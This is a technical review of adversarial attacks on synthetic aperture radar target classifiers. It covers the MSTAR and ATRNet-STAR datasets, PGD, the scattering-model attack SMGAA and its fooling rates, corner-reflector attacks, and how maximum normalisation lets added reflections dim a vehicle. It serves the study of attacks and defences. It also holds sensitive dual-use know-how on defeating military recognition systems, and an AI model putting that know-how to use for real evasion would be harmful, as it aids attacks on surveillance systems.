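# Adversarial attacks on radar target classifiers, and defences by preprocessing and detection

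## How a radar classifier works and what an attacker can change

A radar target classifier is a neural network that identifies the object in a radar measurement. The object is usually a vehicle, and the measurement is usually an image from a synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines echoes gathered along a flight path into a detailed image of the ground. SAR works through cloud and in the dark, so its images are useful for military surveillance, monitoring shipping and disaster relief. Software that finds and identifies objects in these images is called automatic target recognition (ATR), and engineers have worked on it for about fifty years.

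Someone who knows how a neural network of this kind computes its answer can work out a small change to the input that makes it give the wrong answer. In a photograph the change is typically a faint pattern spread across the pixels, but in radar it can also be a few extra reflections near the vehicle. Routine steps in processing radar images, such as rescaling the brightness, can make the effect worse. Researchers have responded with defences that filter or rescale the image before it reaches the network, and with detectors that flag suspect images. Nearly all the evidence on attacks and defences comes from simulation on public data, most of it from a single collection of images made in the United States in the 1990s.

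### From echo to label

The radar sends out pulses and records their echoes. An echo's delay gives the distance to the object that reflected it, and the radar can separate two reflectors if their distances differ by at least c/2B, where c is the speed of light and B is the pulse's bandwidth. To separate reflectors along the flight path, the radar uses the movement of the aircraft carrying it. The aircraft's distance to a given spot changes by fractions of a wavelength from pulse to pulse, which shifts the phase of the echo (the point the wave has reached in its cycle). A computer removes the shift that the geometry predicts for that spot and adds the echoes together, so that echoes from the spot reinforce each other and echoes from elsewhere largely cancel. The resulting resolution along the flight path is about λ/(4 sin(φ/2)), where λ is the wavelength and φ is the span of angles from which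 the radar viewed the spot.

*Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) lists a centre frequency of 9.6 GHz, a bandwidth of 0.59 GHz and an angular span of 0.051 radians, or about three degrees, for the standard public images. These values give a resolution cell of roughly 25 by 31 centimetres, so a tank is a few dozen cells long and fewer wide.

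Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) show the later steps in *ATRNet-STAR*, a more recent collection. They flew a radar on a drone at 10 metres a second and sent about 125 pulses a second, one for every 8 centimetres of flight. They recorded the drone's path with satellite positioning and motion sensors and corrected the echoes for the drone's wobble. A focusing algorithm then turned the echoes into a complex-valued image, in which each pixel holds two numbers that together give the echo's strength and phase. The team projected this image onto the ground plane, compressed the strengths to 8 bits on a non-linear scale, drew a box around every vehicle and cut out chips of 128 by 128 pixels.

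Most classifiers discard the phase and use only the magnitude, which for a pixel with the two numbers a and b is √(a² + b²). Peng and colleagues then follow the usual steps: they scale each chip to values between 0 and 1, train the network on random 88 by 88 patches and test it on the central patch of the same size. The network returns a score for each class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. One common scaling method, maximum normalisation, divides every pixel by the brightest one, so changing a single pixel can change all the others.

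A working system has to find a vehicle before it can classify it. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, trace the classic design to Lincoln Laboratory in 1993. In that design, one stage searches a large scene for candidate regions, a second removes false alarms, and a third classifies what remains. Experiments that start from a chip, a small image already centred on the vehicle, skip the first two stages. An attack that succeeds on such a chip might, in a full system, also make the detector miss the vehicle or make the vehicle easier to detect.

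### Bright points, clutter and shadow

A SAR image of a tank shows a cluster of bright points on a grainy field, with a dark patch on the side away from the radar. The points come from scatterers, which are structures such as corners and edges that send a distinct echo back. Two or three metal faces at right angles return a wave towards its source, while a smooth plate tilted away from the radar reflects it elsewhere and appears dark. The pattern therefore changes as the vehicle turns. According to Zhou and colleagues, even a relatively small change of viewing angle can alter which scatterers dominate.

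The grainy field is clutter, the echoes from the ground around the target. Each cell of grass contains many small reflectors whose echoes combine with more or less random phases, so the total echo is strong in some cells and weak in others. Radar engineers call this grain speckle. The dark patch is a shadow, which forms because the radar waves arrive at a slant and the vehicle stops them from reaching the ground behind it. The shadow's shape gives some information about the vehicle's outline.

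The brightest points can be tens of decibels stronger than the grass (every 10 decibels is a factor of ten in power). Much of this gap comes from the way echoes add. Take a surface made of 1,000 small patches, each returning an echo of amplitude 1. If all the echoes arrive in step, the amplitudes sum to 1,000, and the power, which is the square of the amplitude, is a million. If the phases are random, the power averages only 1,000. Alignment therefore accounts for 30 decibels in this example, and metal adds to the gap because it reflects radio waves better than soil does. The classifier receives magnitudes, and a gap of 40 decibels is a magnitude ratio of 100 to 1.

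### The MSTAR images

Most research on SAR classifiers uses MSTAR, a dataset named after the US Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition programme, which the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Air Force Research Laboratory funded. It contains radar images of ten vehicle types: two tanks, four lighter armoured vehicles, a self-propelled howitzer, an air-defence vehicle, a truck and a bulldozer. The images show each vehicle from all sides, in steps of about one degree. Researchers usually train on 2,747 images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees (the radar beam's angle below horizontal) and test on 2,425 taken at 15 degrees. Each class has only 232 to 299 training images. This split also lists one serial number per class, so the T-72 in the test images is the same individual tank as in the training images, seen at a depression angle two degrees lower.

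In the results Zhou and colleagues collected, accuracy on this test rose from 90% for a 2001 method to 99.13% for a 2016 convolutional network and 99.95% in 2025. The last figure means about one mistake in 2,425 images.

Some of that accuracy may come from the background rather than the vehicle. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of every MSTAR chip, in both training and testing, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A modern network still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. (Shaya used a larger release of MSTAR, with 3,671 training and 3,203 test images.) Cropping to 88 by 88 pixels would remove that frame entirely, but it leaves a band of ground closer to the vehicle, and Shaya found identifying information throughout the clutter. The crop therefore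 probably reduces the network's reliance on the background without eliminating it. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) reached a similar conclusion using Shapley values, which divide the credit for an answer among parts of the input. It attributes this reliance to similarities in clutter texture and in the ratio of target to clutter strength, and adds that testing on MSTAR normally doesn't reveal the problem because the images share the same kind of background.

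ATRNet-STAR, the drone collection, is an attempt at a harder test: 40 civilian vehicle types in five scenes, at four depression angles. Liu and colleagues count 194,324 images, though Shaya points out that this total includes each image twice, in two coordinate systems. Shaya ran the same masking experiment on it, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Test | Whole chip | Vehicle blanked out | Vehicle only |
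|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1 | 73.3 | 98.5 |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8 | 63.3 | 87.3 |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8 | 6.9 | 30.8 |

In new scenes, the network does better without the background. Foundation models, large networks that learn from a broad range of images before being adapted to a task, have not solved this problem. SARATR-X, which learned from about 180,000 SAR images, relied more heavily on the MSTAR background than Shaya's other network, which had learned from photographs, and reached only 16.8% accuracy in the new scenes. Accuracy also falls when the viewing angle is further from those in the training data. With the amount of training data held fixed, accuracy on ATRNet-STAR averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. As of 2025 and 2026, SAR recognition is therefore close to perfect on its old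 benchmark but poor once the scene or angle changes much. Zhou and colleagues add that research still lacks a systematic evaluation of how well SAR foundation models resist attack.

MSTAR remains useful for studying attacks because teams can compare results on the same images, and because the release includes the complex-valued data and imaging parameters needed to simulate an added reflection. A defence that fails even on MSTAR is unlikely to be useful. Successes are harder to interpret, because a high fooling rate may partly reflect how easily an attacker can disrupt the classifier's reliance on background clutter, and a successful defence has been shown to work only for one sensor, on open grassland, with a two-degree change in viewing angle.

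### What counts as an attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to make the classifier err, with the alteration kept inside a stated limit. Write x for the image, y for its true class and F for the classifier. The attacker looks for a change δ such that

F(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The value of p determines what the limit ε restricts. For p = ∞, no single pixel may change by more than ε. For p = 2, ε limits the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and for p = 0, it limits the number of altered pixels.

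The limit on how much an attack can change each pixel, ε, is usually meant to keep people from noticing the change. This reasoning comes from work on photographs and fits radar rather badly. A typical limit is 16/255, or about 0.063, on pixels scaled to between 0 and 1. If the grass in a radar image is 40 decibels below the brightest point, its magnitude on a linear scale is 0.01, so the permitted change is about six times as strong as the grass. Whether an analyst would see the change depends on how the software displays the image. A small ε in a SAR paper is best read as a convention for comparing attacks.

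The standard way to search for δ is projected gradient descent (PGD). From the network's internals one can compute how the loss L, a number that grows as the answer gets worse, responds to each pixel. PGD moves every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss,

x ← x + α · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)),

pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value, and repeats. This is a white-box attack, because it needs the network's internals. A black-box attack does without them. The attacker may send queries to the network and watch the answers, or may build the example on a substitute network and rely on its fooling the real one too.

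Researchers began trying such attacks on SAR classifiers around 2020. At first they used methods from photograph research unchanged, and found the networks extremely vulnerable to very small changes. Peng and colleagues conclude from their review of this early work that examples built for one SAR network transfer well to others, and that more complex networks tended to be more vulnerable. Researchers later made the search for such changes faster or adapted it to speckle.

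*An Empirical Study of Fully Black-Box and Universal Adversarial Attack* (Peng, Peng, Yong and colleagues, 2022) shows why black-box results need to be compared with random noise. The team computed a single fixed pattern without access to the victim networks or their training data. Added to each image at a strength of 16/255, it fooled eight networks 64.6% of the time on average. At one of the strengths tested, uniform random noise never fooled the small SAR network A-ConvNet, while the pattern fooled it on 38.3% of images, so the attack clearly worked on that network. On ShuffleNetV2, a light network designed for photographs, noise had a 72.9% success rate and the pattern 76.6%, so the pattern added almost nothing to the effect of noise of the same strength.

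These percentages are fooling rates, the share of correctly classified images that the network misclassifies once they are attacked. Leaving out images that the network already misclassified keeps its ordinary mistakes from counting as successful attacks. In their work on scatterers, Peng and colleagues did this by drawing 1,000 test images, 100 per class, that all eight of their networks had classified correctly.

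The best-known defence is adversarial training. During training, the defender repeatedly attacks the current network and teaches it the right label for the attacked images. The defender picks the network's weights to minimise the average of max L(x + δ, y), with the maximum taken over all changes δ inside the limit. Its weakness is that it covers only the kind of change the defender thought to include.

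Any defence also has to contend with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of that defence. If the defender smooths the image before classifying it, an adaptive attacker includes the smoothing in the calculation and looks for a change that survives it. Many defences perform well against attacks designed for an undefended network, but that is little evidence that they would stop an adaptive attack.

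### Where the change can enter

So far, we have assumed that δ is already in the image. An attacker can add it at three points in the chain from echo to label: the stored image, the radar signal and the scene on the ground.

An attack on the stored image changes its pixel values. The victim's own system produces that image. Its antenna receives the echoes, and its computer focuses them, scales the result and passes it to the network. To alter pixels between those steps, an outsider must have broken into the computer or the data link. The exception is a service that classifies any image a user uploads, which Peng and colleagues mention as the case in which digital examples can go straight to the network. Standard PGD requires more access, because it calculates the change from the image it will alter. The intruder must read the image, know the network and write the result back before classification.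 Someone with that much control might find it easier to replace the label. If the intruder uses a fixed pattern that works on most images, they don't need to read each image, but they must still write the changes into the data.

An attacker can transmit a false signal that the radar receives together with the true echoes, without tampering with the victim's computer. *A Survey of Adversarial Attacks on SAR Target Recognition* (Ruan, Cui and Mao, 2024) discusses interference signals with finely adjustable amplitude and phase. The false signal goes through the same focusing as the true echoes, so the attacker can shape the image only indirectly and has to know a good deal about the radar.

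An attack on the scene changes what reflects the radar signal. The attacker needs no access to anyone's electronics, but must decide on the change before the radar passes and may not know the direction of view. The attacker also cannot set individual pixels from the ground, because a single reflector appears in the image as a peak with fainter side lobes, whose form depends on both the radar and the reflector. There is no obvious way to use metal objects to reproduce the faint patterns that PGD spreads across the whole image. Researchers therefore developed attacks that add a few scatterers according to a physical formula. Ruan and colleagues call much of that work pseudo-physical, because it applies the formula to a finished image instead of passing the added echo through the actual imaging process.

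## Adding a few scatterers to the image: the scattering-model attack of 2022

In 2022 Peng and colleagues published the Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Attack (SMGAA). It adds one to three simulated reflections, called adversarial scatterers, to a finished SAR image and adjusts their position, strength and shape until the classifier gives a wrong answer. A year earlier, a team led by Dang had tried a similar idea on an easier problem and fooled an older type of two-class classifier on 42% of images. Peng and colleagues tested SMGAA on eight neural networks and ten classes, partly to generate examples for adversarial training.

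Restricting the attack to scatterers removes most of the freedom that PGD has. PGD can change each of the 7,744 pixels in an 88 by 88 image separately, whereas SMGAA sets only seven numbers per scatterer, or 21 for three scatterers. A formula from radar engineering determines how those numbers change the image.

### The echo of one scatterer

The formula is the attributed scattering center model (ASCM), which dates from the 1990s. It gives the echo of a simple structure as

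E(f, φ) = A · (j f/f_c)^α · exp(−j (4πf/c)(x cos φ + y sin φ)) · sinc((2πf/c) L sin(φ − φ̄)) · exp(−2πf γ sin φ).

Here f is the frequency, φ is the angle from which the radar views the scene (zero at the middle of the flight segment), f_c is the centre frequency, c is the speed of light and j is the square root of −1. E is a complex number that gives the echo's strength and phase. The other seven symbols, A, x, y, α, γ, L and φ̄, describe the scatterer.

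The amplitude A sets the overall strength. The coordinates x and y give the scatterer's position along the line of sight and along the flight path, and they affect only the phase. Seen from angle φ, the scatterer is x cos φ + y sin φ further away than the centre of the scene. The wave travels this extra distance twice, and its phase changes by 2π for every wavelength c/f, which gives the factor 4πf/c.

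The length L and the orientation φ̄ affect the echo through the sinc function, sin(u)/u, which equals 1 at u = 0 and falls to zero at u = π. A long straight edge reflects strongly only towards a radar that faces it squarely. At other angles, the echoes from its two ends travel different distances and arrive out of step. SMGAA allows lengths of up to five pixels, or about a metre. At a wavelength of 3.1 centimetres, the echo of a one-metre edge falls to zero when the radar is 0.9 degrees off the perpendicular.

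The last two parameters describe slower changes in strength, α with frequency and γ with viewing angle, and neither has much effect here. The radar's frequency stays within about 3% of its centre value, so even α = 1 changes the strength by only 3%. The largest γ that SMGAA allows changes it by about 5% at the edges of the angular span.

Engineers use α and L to tell types of structure apart. SMGAA draws its scatterers from these eight:

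| α | Point-like (L = 0) | Extended (L > 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | three plates at right angles (trihedral) | two plates at a right angle (dihedral) |
| 0.5 | top hat | cylinder |
| 0 | sphere | edge seen broadside |
| −0.5 | none | diffraction at an edge |
| −1 | diffraction at a corner | none |

When there are several scatterers, the model adds their complex echoes. This approximation works well when the structures are much larger than the wavelength, as most parts of a vehicle are at a wavelength of 3 centimetres.

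### From echoes to an image

SMGAA computes the summed echo at 85 frequencies across the radar's band and at 85 angles across its span of about three degrees. Each pair (f, φ) works like a pair of polar coordinates, with frequency as the distance from the origin, so the samples form a small slice of a fan. The method resamples them onto a rectangular grid with the coordinates

f_x = f cos φ and f_y = f sin φ.

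On this grid, the factor that contains the position becomes exp(−j (4π/c)(x f_x + y f_y)). This is a regular ripple whose spacing along f_x depends on x and along f_y depends on y. An inverse Fourier transform converts each scatterer's ripple into a bright point at its position (x, y) in the image.

Before the transform, SMGAA multiplies the data by a Taylor window and then pads the grid with zeros to 128 by 128 samples. The window tapers the data towards the edges of the grid, where they would otherwise stop abruptly and produce strong side lobes around each peak. It is set to keep the side lobes about 35 decibels below the peak. Padding brings the pixels closer together, to about two thirds of a resolution cell apart, so even a point-like scatterer covers several pixels, but it adds no detail.

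After the transform, SMGAA keeps the magnitude of each pixel and discards the phase. It adds these magnitudes to those in the image of the vehicle and clips any sum above 1 to 1. Every step from the seven parameters to the attacked image is differentiable, so the attacker can calculate how a small change in, for example, a scatterer's position would affect the network's loss.

### The search for effective scatterers

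Following this gradient from a single starting point tends to fail because the loss has many local peaks. A scatterer may reach a position where every small move weakens the attack, even though a much better position exists a few metres away. Peng and colleagues deal with this in several ways.

The algorithm starts each scatterer at a random point on the vehicle or in its shadow, using a published set of outlines for the MSTAR images. It picks one of the eight structure types at random and keeps that type's α fixed from then on. For point-like types, it also keeps the length at zero. It draws the other parameters at random from their permitted ranges.

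In each round, the algorithm moves every adjustable parameter in the direction that raises the loss. It draws the step size from a normal distribution, whose mean for position starts at half a pixel. If the step raises the loss, the algorithm keeps it and moves the mean halfway towards that step size. Otherwise, it still keeps the step half the time, which lets a scatterer leave a local peak.

The algorithm runs 100 independent candidate solutions in parallel for up to 90 rounds. It stops early when one candidate lowers the network's confidence in the true class below 10%. An attack on one image therefore involves up to 9,000 altered versions of it. In a test of the algorithm's separate components, the choice of starting points improved the results markedly, and the adaptive step size also helped.

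Like PGD, SMGAA needs the network's internals and the clean image, and it solves a new optimization problem for each image. An attacker on the ground must act before the radar passes, so they could not run it in this form.

### Fooling rates on eight networks

Peng and colleagues ran the attack on their 1,000 test images and obtained these fooling rates, in per cent:

| Network | One scatterer | Two | Three |
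|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 67.3 | 87.4 | 93.0 |
| VGG11 | 49.5 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| ResNet50 | 50.2 | 73.2 | 85.3 |
| DenseNet121 | 43.8 | 69.0 | 81.7 |
| MobileNetV2 | 39.5 | 62.8 | 74.8 |
| AConvNet | 60.4 | 82.4 | 91.9 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 59.2 | 79.4 | 88.8 |
| SqueezeNet | 59.6 | 83.9 | 92.3 |
| Mean | 53.7 | 77.1 | 87.2 |

The attack can cause errors with high confidence. In one example, AConvNet labelled a 2S1 self-propelled howitzer as a tank with 97.43% confidence. The attack only pushes the network away from the true class, without targeting a particular new one. Images of a given vehicle mostly end up in two to five other classes, which are similar across the networks.

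Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, compared optimised and random scatterers in a different simulation. They used four metal corner reflectors pointing in four directions, so that one faced the radar from almost any side. Reflectors with optimised positions and orientations fooled AConvNet on 69.1% of images, while random ones that covered the same directions fooled it on 7.4%. At least for that network, most of the effect therefore comes from the optimisation rather than from simply adding bright points.

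Comparing SMGAA with pixel attacks is harder because it requires choosing what counts as an equal change. Peng and colleagues limited PGD to the average change per pixel that SMGAA caused, which with one scatterer was about 0.8/255, a twentieth of the usual 16/255. Under this limit, PGD had a mean fooling rate of 42.4%, but it fooled MobileNetV2 on every image and AConvNet on only 2.3%. A single scatterer fooled MobileNetV2 least often of the eight networks and AConvNet second most often. A network's resistance to faint changes across the whole image is evidently a poor predictor of its resistance to a few bright points.

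A fairer comparison may be the speckle-variant attack, an earlier pixel attack by members of the same team, because it had the same limit on the square root of the summed squared changes. It fooled the networks on 80.0% of images when the limit matched one scatterer and 85.6% when it matched three, compared with 53.7% and 87.2% for SMGAA. Using the scattering formula thus makes the attack much less successful with one scatterer, but not with three.

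All these rates are for white-box attacks. When Peng and colleagues tested images made for one network on another, three scatterers had a mean fooling rate of 25.7%. Scatterers computed on VGG11 transferred best, averaging 33.0% on the other seven networks. The speckle-variant attack transferred better, at 38.3%, while PGD, under its tight limit, reached only 1.3%. So an attacker who has to guess the network would fail on about three images in four, even with exact control over the scatterers and a copy of the image to be altered.

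### Which scatterers work

The starting position of the search affects the fooling rate. In a smaller run with one scatterer, 100 images, 50 candidates and 50 rounds, the mean fooling rate was 45.6% when the search began on the vehicle or in its shadow, 34.0% when it could begin anywhere, and 20.9% when it began in the background. These figures compare only starting positions, because the scatterer could then move anywhere in the image.

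Peng and colleagues also repeated the attack a hundred times per image and mapped where the scatterers ended up. The scatterers were mainly along the vehicle's sides and in shadowed areas on and behind it. The researchers suggest that the networks have learned the target's structure and react strongly when something deforms it. That is plausible, though a bright point also produces the greatest contrast where the image is darkest.

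Extended scatterers did much better than point-like ones. When all candidates were of one type, the extended types had an average fooling rate of 57.5%. Peng and colleagues report a gap of 35.1%, so the point-like types averaged about 22% if the gap is in percentage points. They attribute the difference to how many pixels each type changes.

The attack looks less practical than its headline success rates suggest, because SMGAA only considers extended scatterers that face the radar to within 1.5 degrees. If a one-metre edge is turned more than about 2.4 degrees from the centre of the radar's view, the main part of its echo misses the radar. The attacker would therefore have to know the direction of view very precisely. The trihedral corner reflector, which most later studies use, sends an echo back over a wide range of angles, but it belongs to the weaker group.

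To see how exact the other parameters had to be, Peng and colleagues took successful single scatterers and altered one parameter at a time. Changing α or γ did not affect the fooling rate, as expected from their tiny effect on the image. Making the scatterer much stronger or much weaker reduced the rate, as did making it much longer, because the same energy then spreads over more pixels. Errors in distance from the radar reduced the rate more than errors along the flight path, the direction in which extended scatterers stretch across several pixels anyway.

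Peng and colleagues conclude that an attacker would not need to engineer a material's frequency response and would have some tolerance in the other attributes. The first conclusion seems right. The second depends on simulated images behaving like real ones when a scatterer moves, which they don't when the scatterer is on the vehicle itself.

### Adding magnitudes instead of echoes

SMGAA takes the magnitudes of the two images before adding them, so the result is not generally equivalent to adding the two radar signals. The paper claims in a footnote that it is equivalent, because the Fourier transform is linear. That holds for complex images, where the transform of two summed echoes equals the sum of their separate transforms, but taking a magnitude is not linear. For two complex numbers a and b, |a + b| equals |a| + |b| only when both have the same phase or one of them is zero.

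Suppose that at some pixel the vehicle's echo has a magnitude of 0.6 and the scatterer's echo a magnitude of 0.4. If their phases differ by ψ, the radar records

√(0.6² + 0.4² + 2 · 0.6 · 0.4 · cos ψ) = √(0.52 + 0.48 cos ψ).

The result is 1.0 when the echoes are in step, 0.72 when they are a quarter of a cycle apart, and 0.2 when they are exactly opposed. SMGAA uses 1.0 in every case.

The method therefore assumes the brightest possible outcome at every pixel. In this example, the true value averages 0.67 over all phases. For 39% of phases, the scatterer makes the pixel darker than the original 0.6, which SMGAA can't represent. The peak of a real scatterer on the vehicle would also cover several pixels. Because the phase of the vehicle's echo changes from one pixel to the next, the scatterer would brighten some pixels and darken others instead of producing a clean bright spot.

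The phase is also very sensitive to distance. Moving a scatterer a quarter of a wavelength towards the radar, less than 8 millimetres, shortens the round trip by half a wavelength and turns the 1.0 into 0.2. A shift this small barely changes SMGAA's simulated images, because a pixel is roughly 20 centimetres wide. Peng and colleagues therefore measured the attack's tolerance for misplaced bright spots. Their result doesn't show that a real scatterer on a strongly reflecting part of the vehicle would have the same effect if it were placed a centimetre away.

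The error from adding magnitudes depends on how bright the pixel already is. Over dark ground with a magnitude of 0.01, adding a scatterer of 0.4 gives between 0.39 and 0.41 whatever the phase, so the error is negligible. It is also negligible in shadow, but Lemeire and colleagues point out that an object there sends nothing back. SMGAA can therefore put a bright point where no such echo could arise. Its scatterers often end up in shadow, so some of its successes probably depend on these impossible echoes, but they are not reported separately in the published success rates.

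That leaves open ground near the vehicle, where both objections are weak. SMGAA was least successful there, with a success rate of 20.9% for searches that began in the background. Some of those successes may have come from scatterers that moved onto the vehicle or into its shadow during the search.

The fooling rates are not necessarily too high, because real scatterers can darken pixels as well as brighten them, and an optimiser that took phase into account might exploit this. But the rates don't measure how often a scatterer would fool the network if nobody could position it to within the millimetres needed to control its phase. Researchers could measure this on the complex MSTAR images by adding the scatterer's complex image to the vehicle's, taking the magnitude, and averaging the fooling rate over many random phases.

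*SAR-AE-SFP (2024)* makes related criticisms. It describes SAR pixel values as coherent sums of echoes, in which phase matters, and, like Ruan and colleagues, classes attacks built on the ASCM as pseudo-physical. These criticisms concern what the rates show about a real radar. They don't affect SMGAA as an attack on stored images, where the laws of reflection don't apply.

### Later attacks built on scattering models

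According to Ruan and colleagues, researchers have since taken the scattering approach in two directions. Some add new scatterers, as SMGAA does. *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers (2023)*, for example, uses a scattering model to simulate a few false objects near the target. Others break the vehicle's own image down into scatterers and then alter those.

Lemeire and colleagues replaced the ASCM's general formula with a calculation for a specific object, a corner reflector made of three square plates 30 centimetres wide. They traced the wave along 15 paths of one, two or three bounces, sent the echo through a simulated radar receiver and focused it into a complex image. Each reflector's brightness therefore changes with the viewing angle according to its shape. SMGAA doesn't model this change beyond the three degrees of one image.

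This let them measure how much the attack depends on knowing the viewing angle. When the attacker knew the angle exactly and the attack was tested on the same image used to optimise it, a single reflector fooled the networks up to 99.2% of the time. When the angle could be off by up to 45 degrees, the average fooling rate fell to 47.3%. With no knowledge of the angle, four reflectors facing different ways fooled AConvNet 69.1% of the time, and eight fooled it 82.2% of the time. According to Lemeire and colleagues, earlier reflector attacks, including SMGAA, had been tested only with a known angle. They decline to compare their fooling rates with those of earlier methods because, they say, the methods model and constrain the reflectors too differently.

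It is unclear whether their simulation accounts for phase. Like Peng and colleagues, they justify adding the reflectors' image to the vehicle's by the linearity of image processing. They describe taking magnitudes as the last step in forming the image, but don't make clear whether they add the MSTAR image before or after that step, which matters because only adding it before accounts for phase. They acknowledge leaving out waves that bounce between the reflectors and the hull, and any blocking of the reflectors by the vehicle.

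A 2026 paper in a Wuhan University journal, *Amplitude Modulation-Guided Adversarial Example Generation Method for SAR Imagery*, reduces the search to the position and amplitude of the scatterers. SMGAA's results suggest that dropping α and γ should not weaken the attack. Dropping length may weaken it, because extended scatterers were more effective. The method finds the vehicle by separating bright pixels from dark ones and cleaning up the outline. It places scatterers only inside that outline, which rules out impossible echoes from the shadow on the ground.

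The method searches with differential evolution, which keeps a set of candidate solutions, creates new ones from the differences between existing ones and retains those that score better. It does not use gradients. It adapts the amplitudes during the search to keep the changes inconspicuous, and limits them to the dynamic range of a SAR system, the span between the weakest and strongest echoes that the system can record. A simulation of the radar echoes then tests whether the changes survive the imaging process. This test is suitable for the phase problem if the simulation combines the vehicle's echoes with the added ones before taking magnitudes. That condition is especially important here because the scatterers are confined to the vehicle, where phase has the greatest effect.

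The mean success rate over ten networks was 35.81%, well below SMGAA's 53.7% for one scatterer. The two tests used different networks, so this difference doesn't establish that greater realism makes the attack less successful. All eight of Peng and colleagues' networks were convolutional, which means they scan an image with small filters. The ten in the 2026 test included Transformers, which compare distant parts of an image directly.

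Transformers may be harder to fool in this way. Ruan and colleagues report results for SAR-SPA, an attack that incorporates the target's scattering parameters and was later described in its own paper, *SAR-SPA* (Cui, Duan and colleagues, 2025). Its success rate ranged from 60.0% to 82.5% on eight convolutional networks, but was 31.0% on one Transformer and 15.2% on another. Random perturbations stayed below 6% on all ten networks. A mean over a mixed set of networks therefore depends heavily on how many are Transformers, so the 35.81% can't show by itself how much an attacker loses by keeping every scatterer on the vehicle.

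## How normalisation and padding can be turned against the classifier

SMGAA clips the attacked image at 1 before the classifier receives it, so an added scatterer can't appear brighter than the brightest point on the vehicle. Many radar systems rescale the image instead. Peng and colleagues describe maximum normalisation as the usual last step of SAR imaging, and with this rescaling an added reflection can also dim the vehicle.

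### How one bright point darkens the whole vehicle

Suppose four pixels on a vehicle have magnitudes of 1.00, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.05, and an attacker adds a response of 1.00 to the first, raising it to 2.00. Clipping at 1 returns that pixel to 1.00 and leaves the others alone, so the classifier receives the same image as it would without the attack. Maximum normalisation divides all four pixels by 2.00, which gives 1.00, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.025. The brightest pixel is back at its original value, but the other three have lost half their magnitude, or 6 decibels.

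The example adds magnitudes, as SMGAA does. If phase is included, the first pixel could be anywhere from 0 to 2.00, and it exceeds 1.00 for two thirds of all phases. If the echoes cancel completely, the second pixel becomes the brightest and normalisation brightens the rest of the vehicle, giving values of 0, 1.00, 0.40 and 0.10. On dark ground, where phase hardly matters, an added reflection dims the vehicle only if it is stronger than the vehicle's brightest point. Above that level, the dimming has no upper limit, and a reflection ten times as strong as the vehicle's peak would reduce the vehicle to a tenth of its former magnitude.

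Dimming the image can change the label even though the vehicle keeps its shape. Most operations in a convolutional network scale with their input, so on their own they would halve the scores when every pixel halves, and the same class would stay highest. But nearly every network also adds learned constants, which stay the same size when the image dims. They then have more influence relative to the vehicle's echoes, and the order of the scores can change. Training only on images in which the vehicle's own peak equals 1 does not prepare a network for this.

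Multiplying the image back to its old brightness reverses normalisation, but rounding the pixel values destroys information. In an 8-bit image with a linear scale, a pixel of 0.05 has grey level 13 out of 255. After a tenfold reduction it has level 1, and every pixel originally below about 0.02 becomes 0.

The order of the processing steps also matters. If a system applies maximum normalisation to the whole chip before cropping to the central patch, a bright object near the edge darkens the vehicle, and the crop then removes the object, so the cause of the darkening is not visible in the classifier's input. Cropping first avoids this.

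### What SMGAA's amplitude experiment measured

Peng and colleagues illustrate the effect with a point-like response of 0.18 and a vehicle whose brightest pixel is 1. If the two peaks coincide, their sum is 1.18. Clipping discards the excess, whereas maximum normalisation reduces the rest of the vehicle to 85% of its magnitude. The team regards this as a weakness that SMGAA could exploit. To test it, they let a single scatterer become slightly stronger than the vehicle's brightest point and repeated the attack on 100 images:

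| Limit on the scatterer's strength (dB) | Limit as a multiple of the vehicle's peak | Mean fooling rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 45.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 69.0 |
| 1.0 | 1.12 | 76.9 |
| 1.5 | 1.19 | 79.3 |

(The paper's text gives increases of 22.5, 30.4 and 32.8 points, each 0.9 lower than these figures imply. Those increases fit a starting value of 46.5, so the digits of 45.6 have probably changed places.)

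An increase of 23 points is large for a scatterer that is only 6% stronger, but the explanation isn't certain, because Peng and colleagues don't state whether they clipped or renormalised the images in this experiment. They introduce it as a test of suppression through maximum normalisation, which suggests that they renormalised, but their published algorithm clips. The results at 0 dB are also identical, for every network, to those of another run with the standard settings, so that row almost certainly comes from clipped images.

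If the team renormalised only the images in the other three rows, the step from 0 to 0.5 dB changed both the permitted strength and the treatment of the image afterwards. The scatterer could then dim the vehicle by far more than its own small excess. At the 1.5 dB limit, a scatterer on dark ground would reduce the vehicle's magnitude by about 16%, but one that coincided with the vehicle's peak would reduce the rest of the vehicle by 54%, because SMGAA adds the magnitudes. If the team clipped throughout, no dimming took place, and the increase must have come from something else, such as a larger area of saturated pixels. The search might also have worked better, because it resets any scatterer above the limit to a random lower strength, and it would do this less often with a higher limit.

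The fooling rate rose most on DenseNet121 (from 33% to 80%), MobileNetV2 (from 34% to 77%) and ShuffleNetV2 (from 45% to 86%). In the comparison with one scatterer, PGD, which makes faint changes across the whole picture, had fooled the same three networks on 88% to 100% of images, and none of the other five on more than 28%. Dimming a vehicle by a few per cent is also a faint change across much of the picture, so the pattern is consistent with renormalisation being the cause. The evidence is thin, though, because DenseNet121 and MobileNetV2 also started with the lowest rates and had the most room to rise.

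The experiment therefore shows that SMGAA succeeds more often when its scatterer is allowed to be slightly brighter than the vehicle, but not how much of the gain comes from dimming. To measure that, researchers could attack each image once, classify the result both clipped and renormalised, and then classify a clean image dimmed by the same factor. The last test matters most because it would show whether dimming alone makes a network fail.

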